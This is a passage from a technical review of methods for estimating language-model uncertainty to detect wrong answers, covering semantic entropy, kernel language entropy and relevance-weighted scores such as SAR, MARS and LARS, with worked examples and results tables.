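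One likely reason that division sometimes works better than subtraction is that both the average and the spread of total surprisal grow with length. If some texts are harder than others at every token, the gap in total surprisal between a hard text and an easy one widens with each token. Subtracting a line removes the average trend but leaves long outputs with the most extreme residuals, at both ends of the ranking, whereas division shrinks the spread. Subtraction should work better when the uncertainty is concentrated in a few key tokens.

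The maths problems show why the second version can leave a score almost unchanged. Longer solutions were less often correct, with a slope of −0.28 for Llama, and the plain estimate rose with length at nearly the same rate, 0.27, so the method removed one trend and added back an almost identical one. Dividing by length slightly reduced error detection for both models, as expected when longer answers are more likely to be wrong.

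On XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, all four scores stayed between 0% and 4%, so correcting for length could not rescue them.

A straight line may also be too simple. Vashurin and colleagues consider it a reasonable first approximation, but when they fitted a cubic curve instead, the plain estimate's average for Llama on translation rose from 34% to 38%. The fit has to be redone for each model and task, because the slopes vary almost fourfold even within translation. Regression also can't correct the estimate for a single question when there are no comparable outputs to fit. Both regression and division treat every token alike, whether it is a key name or filler, and relevance weights are meant to solve this problem.

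## Different wordings of the same answer

Besides answer length, predictive entropy depends on how a model spreads its probability over sentences that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that might write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". The choice makes no difference to the user, but predictive entropy counts the two sentences as different answers.

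In the earlier example, a model names Paris with probability 0.5, Rome with 0.4 and London with 0.1, and the entropy is 0.943 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces Rome, the entropy is still 0.943 nats, although 90% of the probability is now on answers that mean Paris.

### Splitting entropy into meaning and wording

Let C be the meaning of the answer Y. If every answer has exactly one meaning, the probability of an answer is the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over answers gives

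H(Y | x) = H(C | x) + H(Y | C, x)

The first term is semantic entropy. The second is the entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed, averaged over meanings. In the Paris example,

H(C | x) = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

H(Y | C, x) = 0.9 × 0.687 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.618

The 0.687 is the entropy of the choice between "Paris" (probability 5/9) and "It's Paris" (4/9) when the meaning is Paris. London has only one wording, so it adds nothing. The two terms add up to 0.943, about two thirds of which comes from wording.

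*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) derives the same split for the KL divergence between two distributions over texts. Neither part can be negative, so the divergence computed over groups alone can't exceed the full divergence, just as semantic entropy can't exceed predictive entropy.

Wording entropy does harm when it varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. If it were the same for every question, it would add a constant to every score and leave the AUROC unchanged. Suppose a model answers one question with twenty equally likely sentences that all mean Paris, and another with two equally likely cities, each in a single wording. The predictive entropies are 3.00 and 0.69 nats, so the first question looks far more uncertain, although the semantic entropies are 0 and 0.69 nats.

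### How semantic entropy works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample K answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the distribution over groups.

The second step puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. To test for entailment, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a relatively small model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They put the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and entails nothing.

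The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions. These take little compute next to generating the answers with a much larger model.

Comparing each new answer only with the first member of a group assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A real classifier's judgments don't always follow this rule, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but rarely saw it matter. Their classifier matched 92.7% of 300 hand-made labels on TriviaQA and about 95% of 300 on CoQA. On CoQA answers sampled at temperature 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61%, and length-normalised predictive entropy detected errors better than semantic entropy.

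### Estimating semantic entropy from a sample

The last two steps are harder than they look, because a sample contains only some of the possible meanings and only some of the wordings of each. Kuhn and colleagues' formula averages the surprisals of the groups found:

SE ≈ −(1/M) Σⱼ ln p(cⱼ | x), summed over the M groups in the sample

This estimate is described as unbiased, but it gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. In the Paris example, even with the exact group probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula is right on average only for one or two sampled answers. Beyond two, its bias grows as more answers are sampled.

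Averaging over the K answers instead of the groups would restore the weights. The obstacle is that the probability of a meaning is a sum over all its possible wordings, most of which never appear in the sample. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, object instead that meanings cannot be sampled directly, but sampling an answer and noting its meaning does this.

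The wordings in the sample give a lower bound on this sum. If "Paris" appears but "It's Paris" doesn't, the bound is 0.5 and the true value is 0.9. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) starts from a range of plausible probabilities for the meanings, rules out those that violate the bounds, and estimates the entropy from the rest. Plugging the bounds directly into the average would make the surprisals too high. The error is small in this example but can be larger for full sentences, which may have thousands of wordings. If no two sampled answers are the same and each has its own meaning, plugging in the bounds gives the sequence-level estimate of predictive entropy.

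A third approach ignores the token probabilities and uses the share of sampled answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy and used it for GPT-4, which didn't provide token probabilities at the time. Aichberger and colleagues' "proper" estimator is the same calculation, and they report that it detected errors better than the original estimator.

The table gives the average result of each approach in the Paris example, where the semantic entropy is 0.325 nats.

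| Calculation | 5 answers | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over groups, exact group probabilities | 0.555 | 0.821 | 1.204 |
| Average over answers, using sampled wordings only | 0.383 | 0.329 | 0.325 |
| Share of answers in each group | 0.219 | 0.267 | 0.325 |

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, describe the original group probabilities as biased and use sample shares instead. Each share is an unbiased estimate of its group's probability, but the count-based entropy is a plug-in estimate computed from these shares, so it is too low on average.

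Farquhar and colleagues' main estimator is also a plug-in estimate. It adds up the probabilities in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes −Σ P ln P. It uses length-normalised probabilities, p^(1/T) for an answer with T tokens, which changes the value the estimate approaches. Suppose "Paris" and "London" have two tokens each and "It's Paris" has four, counting end tokens. If each distinct answer counts once, the estimate is 0.46 nats once all three have appeared. If repeated answers count each time, as in the version of the formula in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), the estimate tends to 0.18 nats as more answers are sampled.

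Despite this, the main estimator and the count-based one usually give similar results. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the two estimators' distributions over groups for five models and four datasets, and found a KL divergence of at most 0.018 and usually below 0.01. Token probabilities therefore add little to semantic entropy in this form.

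### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2023 on OPT, a family of open models that is now several generations old, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA and TriviaQA, and sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.5. The results for the largest model were:

| | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 82.3% | 50.6% |
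| Distinct meanings, right answers | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Distinct meanings, wrong answers | 1.77 | 3.89 |
| AUROC, number of distinct meanings | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |

When the model was wrong on TriviaQA, its ten answers had about twice as many distinct meanings as when it was right. Just counting the meanings worked almost as well on that dataset as length-normalised predictive entropy. Semantic entropy outperformed the normalised score by only 0.01 to 0.03, but the gap widened with more samples. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the widening to better handling of duplicates.

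Farquhar and colleagues found a much larger gain in 2024. They asked for complete sentences instead of short phrases, and the answers averaged 96 characters. They tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and school maths, with 400 questions per dataset, and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for length-normalised predictive entropy.

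The split would suggest a larger gain, because a sentence can vary in more ways than a short phrase without changing its meaning. But the models, questions and entailment judge also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

The method needs an extra step for text that makes many claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and break them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. Resampling a sentence didn't work, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim could answer, then answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

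### When the grouping goes wrong

The quality of a semantic entropy estimate depends on how accurately the classifier groups answers by meaning. The estimate still includes some entropy from wording if the classifier separates answers that mean the same thing, and it misses real uncertainty if the classifier merges answers that differ in meaning.

Two-way entailment is a strict test, and answers that differ only in detail can fail it. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes the date 1 October 1998. The date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the date, so Farquhar and colleagues' method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule that matches two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This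 rule would group the date with the year. But if "1998" came first, it could also group "May 1998" with "October 1998", because the program compares new answers only with the group's first member.

McCabe and colleagues measured how often such errors happen. A person grouped GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions by meaning, with 100 answers per question. On the questions where the person put all the answers in one group, an entailment classifier labeled 11% of answer pairs as different in meaning, and GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, labeled 20% as different.

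Entailment classifiers have particular trouble recognizing equivalent answers when their lengths differ greatly. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested classifiers on 1,000 such pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was 0.29, on a scale where equivalent answers should score near 1. For 1,000 pairs of a full sentence and a bare name, it was 0.27. These pairs are deliberately hard, so the results don't contradict the accuracy above 90% that Kuhn and colleagues measured on ordinary samples of short answers.

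General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare, have the opposite fault. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, an encoder still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. The answers in each pair shared most of their words, and the encoder could not identify the word that answered the question.

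Hoche and colleagues therefore trained an encoder specifically for this comparison. They sampled several answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark them right or wrong. Training pulled together the encodings of two right answers to the same question, since these should mean the same thing, and pushed apart those of a right and a wrong answer. The encoder reads the question with each answer and runs once per answer instead of once per pair.

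They put the new encoder into four existing methods, including semantic entropy, and tested them on 18 combinations of models and datasets, some with images. It improved 120 of 126 results. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method using its original way of comparing answers. This suggests that poor comparisons were a major weakness of these methods. Unlike the original semantic entropy, the encoder needs marked answers for training, but they can come from a different dataset.

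### Meanings that the sample misses

Even perfect grouping can't reveal a meaning that no sampled answer expresses. McCabe and colleagues therefore estimate the "semantic alphabet size", the number of different meanings a model could produce in answer to a question. They treat this like the problem in ecology of estimating how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings.

The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is an estimate of the share of the total probability that belongs to meanings already seen. If f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once in K answers, the estimated coverage is Ĉ = 1 − f₁/K. Dividing the number of meanings seen by Ĉ gives an estimate of the alphabet size, the total number of possible meanings. For example, if ten answers fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, two meanings appear once, so the estimated coverage is 0.8 and the estimated alphabet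 size is 4/0.8 = 5. The division assumes that all meanings are equally probable, so the estimate tends to be too low when many of them are rare.

An entropy estimate by the statisticians Chao and Shen uses the coverage to correct the observed shares p̂:

Ĥ = −Σ Ĉp̂ᵢ ln(Ĉp̂ᵢ) / [1 − (1 − Ĉp̂ᵢ)^K]

The factor Ĉ shrinks each share to leave some probability for meanings that are missing from the sample. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with this probability appears in the sample at least once, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight. For the groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the correction raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42 nats.

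The correction fails when all the answers have different meanings, because the estimated coverage is then zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use a second count of meanings. Otherwise, they use the larger of the two counts. The second count comes from a network in which the strength of the link between two answers depends on how strongly they entail each other. This count can be fractional, because two answers can be partly similar.

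They tested the estimates with ten answers per question, using semantic entropy from 100 answers as the reference. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged here over the five models. POTATO is their set of 131 questions that each have several correct answers.

| Dataset | Count-based | Chao–Shen | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
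| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the count-based estimate was typically off by about 1.3 nats, which is a large error for a score that can't exceed 2.30. The combined correction had the lowest error for every model on every dataset, but it can overshoot. On three POTATO questions, a very rare meaning appeared among the first ten answers, and the corrected value was about ten times the reference. The reference is also a plug-in estimate, so it is probably somewhat low too.

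Another remedy is to steer the sampling toward new meanings. Aichberger and colleagues find the words that matter most to the meaning of a first answer and replace them. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the claim, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" barely affects it. Park and Cho instead reduce the probability of tokens that would make the new answer resemble an earlier one, and report finding more meanings with the same number of answers. Both methods use importance weights to correct for the changed sampling probabilities, but these weights can make an estimate very noisy, especially for long answers.

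### Similarity instead of groups

Grouping treats any two answers as either equivalent or completely different, which becomes a problem as answers get longer. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of groups. When each of ten answers forms its own group, count-based semantic entropy is always 2.30 nats, so it can't distinguish between such questions. The correlation doesn't show whether longer answers differed more in meaning or the classifier put equivalent answers in separate groups.

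In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) replace the groups with a table of similarities between all pairs of answers. They scale the table so that its diagonal entries, and therefore its eigenvalues, add up to 1, and then compute the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats if the answers are unrelated (s = 0), 0.56 if s = 0.5, 0.20 if s = 0.9, and 0 if they are equivalent (s = 1).

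Semantic entropy is a special case of kernel language entropy. It results when the matrix entry for every pair of answers within a group is P/m, where m is the number of answers in the group and P is their total probability, and entries between groups are zero. Each group then contributes one eigenvalue equal to P and the rest are zero, so the entropy is −Σ P ln P. The version that worked best in practice gets its similarities from entailment labels and doesn't use token probabilities. Across 60 combinations of models and datasets, its AUROC was higher than that of semantic entropy in 72% of cases and higher than that of predictive entropy in 90%. For Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, the AUROCs were 0.84 for kernel language entropy, 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.61 for predictive entropy.

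Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler calculation on the same kind of table. If f is the similarity of two answers and τ is a scaling constant (not the sampling temperature), their score is

SNNE = −(1/K) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(yᵢ, yⱼ)/τ)

With τ = 1, ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten answers with nothing in common score −2.46. These scores can be used to rank questions, but they are not entropies in nats. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five question-answering datasets, and the last column is also averaged over six models.

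| Score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3 mini | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.795 |
| Kernel language entropy, without token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.785 |
| Pairwise similarity (SNNE) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.820 |

Surprisingly, ROUGE-L worked best of the similarity measures, although it measures shared words rather than meaning. Nguyen and colleagues also graded the answers by word overlap with a reference, so some of ROUGE-L's advantage may come from grading errors that correlate with the uncertainty score.

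McCabe and colleagues got a different ranking when they compared eleven measures on five models and three datasets, using a language model to mark the answers. They give each measure a range of ranks to allow for statistical uncertainty. Kernel language entropy and the fractional count of meanings ranked between first and third, and the combined alphabet size between first and fourth. Predictive entropy ranked third or fourth, and pairwise similarity sixth. Both standard versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh.

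Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite order for predictive and semantic entropy. They also sampled with top-k and top-p trimming, while McCabe and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without either. McCabe and colleagues describe their predictive entropy as a plug-in estimate, so their result may not hold for the sequence-level estimate.

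## Weighting words and answers by relevance

Semantic entropy deals with differences between whole answers, but some words in an answer matter more than others. The sequence-level estimate sums the surprisals of all tokens, so uncertainty about a filler word counts as much as uncertainty about the word that answers the question. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a model is asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and replies "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question, but "of" can have a very large surprisal, perhaps because the model usually stops after "density".

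In the invented figures below, one of the four words has probability 0.1 and the other three have 0.9 each. The last column gives "density" a weight of 0.8, "object" 0.1, and "of" and "an" 0.05 each.

| Improbable word | Total surprisal | Average per token | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 2.62 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| "density" | 2.62 | 0.65 | 1.86 |

Only the weighted average distinguishes doubt about the answer from doubt about how to phrase it.

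### Relevance and share of the surprisal

Duan and colleagues measure a token's relevance by deleting it. A similarity model compares the question and full answer with the same text minus the token, and returns a similarity g between 0 and 1. The relevance is

r = 1 − g(question + answer, question + answer without the token)

A relevance near 0 means that deleting the token barely changes the meaning. A token's share of the surprisal is its surprisal divided by the whole answer's surprisal. In the first row of the table, "of" has a share of 88%.

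Duan and colleagues calculated each token's relevance and its share of the surprisal for OPT-13B's answers to CoQA questions, with ten sampled answers per question. They measured similarity with a version of RoBERTa-large, a relatively small language model. Most tokens had low relevance. When the researchers sorted the tokens into ten bins by relevance and added up the shares in each bin, the irrelevant tokens accounted for most of the surprisal. They call this mismatch "generative inequality".

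Filler words can have a larger total surprisal than key words just because there are more of them, even if a typical filler word is no more surprising than a typical key word. If 80% of tokens are filler and all tokens have the same surprisal, filler accounts for 80% of the total. Duan and colleagues chose sums because averages might hide the combined effect of so many irrelevant tokens. Like wording entropy, even a large combined effect makes error detection worse only if it varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness.

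They also define relevance for whole answers. An answer's relevance is the sum of its similarities to the other sampled answers, each multiplied by the other answer's probability. Irrelevant answers had higher surprisal than relevant ones. This follows partly from the definition, because a probable answer often appears several times in the sample, and each duplicate raises its relevance.

### The SAR formulas

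Duan and colleagues call their method SAR, for "Shifting Attention to Relevance". One version weights tokens, another compares answers, and a third combines the two.

The token version divides each relevance by the total for the answer, so that the weights w add up to 1, and then averages the weighted surprisals over the K answers:

TokenSAR = (1/K) Σᵢ Σₜ w_{i,t} × [−ln p(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})]

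If all tokens are equally relevant, this is length-normalised predictive entropy. In a one-token answer the weight is always 1, so the method can change the estimate only for longer answers.

The sentence version raises the probability of answers that resemble the others:

SentSAR = (1/K) Σᵢ −ln [ p(yᵢ | x) + (1/d) Σₖ g(yᵢ, yₖ) p(yₖ | x) ], with k ≠ i

Duan and colleagues set the scaling constant d to 0.001. The formula has a similar purpose to semantic entropy, but it uses degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups. Duan and colleagues chose this approach partly because they judged about 37% of entailment predictions undesirable when they checked long answers to 120 questions by hand.

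The combined version, called SAR, uses the sentence formula but replaces each probability p with p′ = e^(−s), where s is the answer's weighted surprisal from the token version.

To see what the sentence version does, we can compare five draws from the model that answers Paris with probability 0.5 and Rome with 0.4 to draws in which "It's Paris" replaces Rome. Suppose the similarity is 1 between answers that mean the same and 0 otherwise.

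| Sample | Plain estimate | SentSAR, d = 1 | SentSAR, d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "Paris", two "Rome" | 0.78 | −0.15 | −6.54 |
| Three "Paris", two "It's Paris" | 0.78 | −0.83 | −7.52 |

Unlike the plain estimate, SentSAR is lower when the answers agree. But its values are negative, which is impossible for a Shannon entropy. The formula counts the probability of a repeated answer once for each copy, so the total in the second row is 2.3, and dividing by a small d makes it larger still.

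The constant d also has odd effects on long answers. Suppose two answers have surprisals of 10 and 20 nats and a similarity of 0.8. With d = 1, their adjusted surprisals are 10.0 and 10.2 nats, because the improbable answer gains probability from the other. With d = 0.001, they are 10.0 and 3.3 nats, so the less probable answer appears much more certain than the more probable one. In practice, the choice of d mattered little for ranking. For OPT-13B on CoQA, SAR's AUROC was 0.753 with d = 0.001, 0.752 with d = 1 and 0.743 with d = 10.

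### Most of SAR's gain comes from agreement

Duan and colleagues ran their main tests in 2023 on models that are now several generations old. They tested four instruction-tuned models (two sizes of Vicuna, WizardLM 13B and Llama 2 13B chat) on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.5 and graded the greedy answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. They also tested six base models, without instruction tuning, on CoQA and two of them on TriviaQA, with a looser overlap threshold. The table gives average AUROCs.

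| Score | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| Token weights alone | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| Sentence term alone | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| Both (SAR) | 0.724 | 0.742 |

For the instruction-tuned models, token weights improved on predictive entropy by only 0.003, compared with 0.052 for the sentence term. Combining the two was slightly worse than the sentence term alone, so nearly all the gain came from agreement between answers.

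The token weights add up to 1, so length normalisation is equivalent to giving every token the same weight. Compared with equal weights, unequal weights raised the AUROC by 0.034 for the instruction-tuned models, but this did little more than make up for the loss caused by normalising. For the base models, where normalising helped, unequal weights added only 0.003. For OPT-13B on CoQA, the case in which Duan and colleagues had measured generative inequality, token weights raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.752. Reducing the weight of filler words therefore hardly improved error detection there, even though those words may have contributed most of the surprisal.

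SAR requires extra computation for its similarity comparisons. For Vicuna 13B on SciQ, generating five answers and getting their probabilities took 5.3 seconds per question, and comparing the answers added 2.6 seconds. Token weights require a further comparison for every token. However, the sentence term works with as few as two answers per question. With two, it took 2.6 seconds in total and had average AUROCs of 0.708 on SciQ and 0.685 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.692 and 0.657 for predictive entropy from five answers.

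The results also depend on the similarity model. For OPT-13B, SAR's AUROC fell from 0.753 to about 0.74 with two other sentence-similarity models, and to 0.733 when OPT-13B itself judged similarity. These scores were all still above semantic entropy's 0.725, so SAR's advantage doesn't depend on one particular similarity model, at least for general questions.

### Word-Sequence Entropy for medical questions

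Wang and colleagues adapted SAR to medicine, where rare technical terms often split into several tokens. Deleting one token at a time can give parts of the same word very different relevance. Their method, Word-Sequence Entropy, deletes whole words and gives every token in a word the same relevance. Deleting whole words also requires fewer comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also changed how the method measures similarity. General-purpose models may rate medical texts as similar whichever word is removed, which would make every word look irrelevant. They therefore use two models, one that rates similarity and one that gives the probability of entailment, and take the lower of the two scores. They multiply each token's surprisal by its relevance without making the weights add up to 1, so longer answers still tend to score higher. The sentence term has the same form as SAR's, again with a constant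 of 0.001.

The experiments used seven 7-billion-parameter models and five medical datasets, with five answers per question. A similarity model graded the greedy answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

| Dataset | Predictive entropy | Word weights alone | Sentence term alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.712 |
| MedQA | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.560 | 0.584 |
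| MedMCQA | 0.496 | 0.523 | 0.528 | 0.554 |
| PubMedQA | 0.603 | 0.573 | 0.634 | 0.653 |
| MedQuAD | 0.516 | 0.626 | 0.581 | 0.615 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.595 | 0.600 | 0.624 |

Predictive entropy was no better than chance on MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of medical exam questions. The full method improved on it for every dataset, but its AUROC of 0.554 on MedMCQA is still close to useless.

Word weights seem to help more here than token weights did in SAR, but about two thirds of their average gain comes from MedQuAD. MedQuAD's answers are long, and Wang and colleagues did normalise the weights for this dataset, so part of the gain may come from correcting for length. On the other four datasets, word weights added 0.012 on average and the sentence term added 0.031.

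The marking may also favour the method. The model that marked the answers was a smaller relative of the one that measured relevance, so their errors may be correlated, a problem Santilli and colleagues warn about. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with word-overlap marking, leaving out cases where no answer counted as correct. The average AUROC rose from 0.61 for predictive entropy to about 0.65 with word weights and 0.66 with the full method. But nearly half of the gain from word weights came from one of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, Vicuna on PubMedQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.34 to 0.89. Such a large rise suggests that very few answers counted as correct.

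They also used the scores to choose an answer, replacing the greedy answer with the least uncertain of the five samples. When answers were marked by word overlap, choosing by word-weighted surprisal raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on COVID-QA from 18% to 62%. When they were marked by similarity, accuracy rose only from 30% to 34%. Much of the larger gain may come from choosing shorter answers, because the word-weighted score favours them and overlap marking penalises extra words.

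Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable similarity scores are a weakness of methods like theirs. This is a particular problem in specialised fields, where the similarity model may contain less information about the subject than the model it helps check.

### MARS: weights from an answer-checking model

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, measure importance with a model that someone else had trained to judge whether an answer matches a reference. They use the original answer as the reference, delete one phrase, and see how much less likely the model is to accept the shortened version. The weight of a token in an answer with T tokens is

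w = 1/(2T) + u/2

where u is the token's importance and the importances add up to 1. Half of the weight is therefore the same for every token. If "density" had all the importance in "density of an object", it would get a weight of 0.625 and the other words 0.125 each. To avoid a separate comparison for every phrase, Bakman and colleagues trained a small model, with 110 million parameters, to find the phrases and predict their importance in one pass.

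On average across five models, these weights raised the AUROC of length-normalised predictive entropy from 0.701 to 0.752 on TriviaQA, from 0.664 to 0.691 on Natural Questions, and from 0.640 to 0.657 on WebQA. They improved semantic entropy less, raising its AUROC from 0.791 to 0.804 on TriviaQA. On 415 medical questions, the weights raised the AUROC of length-normalised predictive entropy only from 0.596 to 0.603. Bakman and colleagues suggest that probability-based scores did poorly on these questions because the answers needed explanations several sentences long.

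These gains are relative to length-normalised scores. The comparison doesn't include the plain estimate, which did better than the normalised one for Duan and colleagues' instruction-tuned models. Readers can easily miss this because papers often call the normalised score "entropy". *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) also defines entropy that way.

One of their experiments supports treating words or phrases as units. If a model answers "Shakespeare" in two tokens, "Shake" and "speare", nearly all the uncertainty is about "Shake", since "speare" is almost certain to follow. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, giving a phrase's whole weight to its least probable token produced an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.759 for splitting the weight equally among the tokens and 0.706 for giving it all to the most probable token.

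### LARS: learning the whole score

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) argues that no set of hand-designed weights is enough. In "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa", every token may be probable, so a weighted sum of surprisals can't capture the doubt that "might" signals about the name. The type of answer can also bias the probabilities. Llama 2 7B gave dates higher probabilities than people's names on TriviaQA, although its accuracy was similar for both.

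Their method, LARS, replaces the weighted sum with a trained model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on answers that GPT-3.5 had marked right or wrong. The model takes the question and the answer as input, with each answer token followed by a code for its probability. Its output replaces the answer's log-probability in the usual average over samples. The table gives average AUROCs for five models, with five sampled answers per question.

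| Score for each answer | TriviaQA | WebQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal token weights | 0.696 | 0.643 | 0.574 |
| MARS weights | 0.725 | 0.647 | 0.574 |
| SAR token weights | 0.743 | 0.655 | 0.599 |
| LARS, trained on TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.697 | 0.597 |
| LARS, trained on GSM8K | – | – | 0.706 |

LARS was far better than hand-designed weights when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. It lost most of this advantage on other trivia-style questions and all of it on maths problems. Yaldiz and colleagues report that 1,000 marked questions were enough to beat the other scoring methods, but a user would probably need to collect new ones for each kind of task.

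LARS also probably no longer measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a version trained on text without probabilities had an AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.736 for MARS weights and 0.734 for SAR's. Adding the probabilities raised it to 0.842. LARS has evidently learned partly to recognise wrong or doubtful answers from their wording. Averaging over five samples didn't help, since LARS applied to just the most likely answer had an average AUROC of 0.846 on TriviaQA.

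Yaldiz and colleagues also tested SAR independently. On TriviaQA, length-normalised probabilities alone gave an average AUROC of 0.696. Adding SAR's token weights raised it to 0.743, adding the sentence term instead raised it to 0.782, and adding both raised it to 0.793. The token weights therefore helped on their own in this test, but most of their benefit disappeared once the score took agreement into account.

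Hand-designed weights may also work less well outside English. With Llama 3 8B, MARS weights improved the AUROC by 0.054 on the English TriviaQA questions but by only 0.003 on a Turkish translation.

### Newer tests and weightings

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* also tested SAR, on newer models including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The sentence term ranked among the top three of 14 scores in 44% of the question-answering tests, the combined version in 13%, and token weights alone in 6%. The paper concludes that weighting tokens by semantic importance was counterproductive in most settings. It may not have tested the original sentence term, because its printed formula adds the similarity term outside the logarithm, so agreement would raise the score instead of lowering it. This may be a misprint, since the text describes the term as reducing uncertainty.

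Researchers still use token weighting despite these results. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge to their training data, uses MARS as its uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) presents LARS as an improvement on MARS and SAR's token weights.

Some newer methods weight words without deleting them. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) weights each token by the attention it receives from later tokens, on the theory that an uncertain token does more damage if much of the later code depends on it. This doesn't require a separate similarity model, but it does require the model's attention values, which company APIs normally don't provide.

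Hoche and colleagues take their weights from the encoder they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The encoder represents each token as a list of numbers and adds these lists to represent the whole answer, so tokens with larger numbers have more influence. Training should increase the numbers for tokens that carry the factual claim and reduce them for tokens that merely vary between paraphrases. The method uses the size of each token's numbers to weight the next-token entropies along a single answer. It needs no deletions, but the encoder and the answering model split text into tokens differently, so the program has to match the two sets of tokens before applying the weights.

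## Long answers and answers preceded by reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A sampled response then has thousands of tokens, of which the user may need only the last few. If R is the reasoning and A the final answer, the chain rule splits the entropy of the whole response into two parts:

H(R, A | x) = H(A | x) + H(R | A, x)

The first part is the final-answer entropy. The second is the entropy of the reasoning for a given final answer, which reflects how many different lines of reasoning lead to it. The split between meaning and wording has the same form, but here the second part can be hundreds of times larger than the first.

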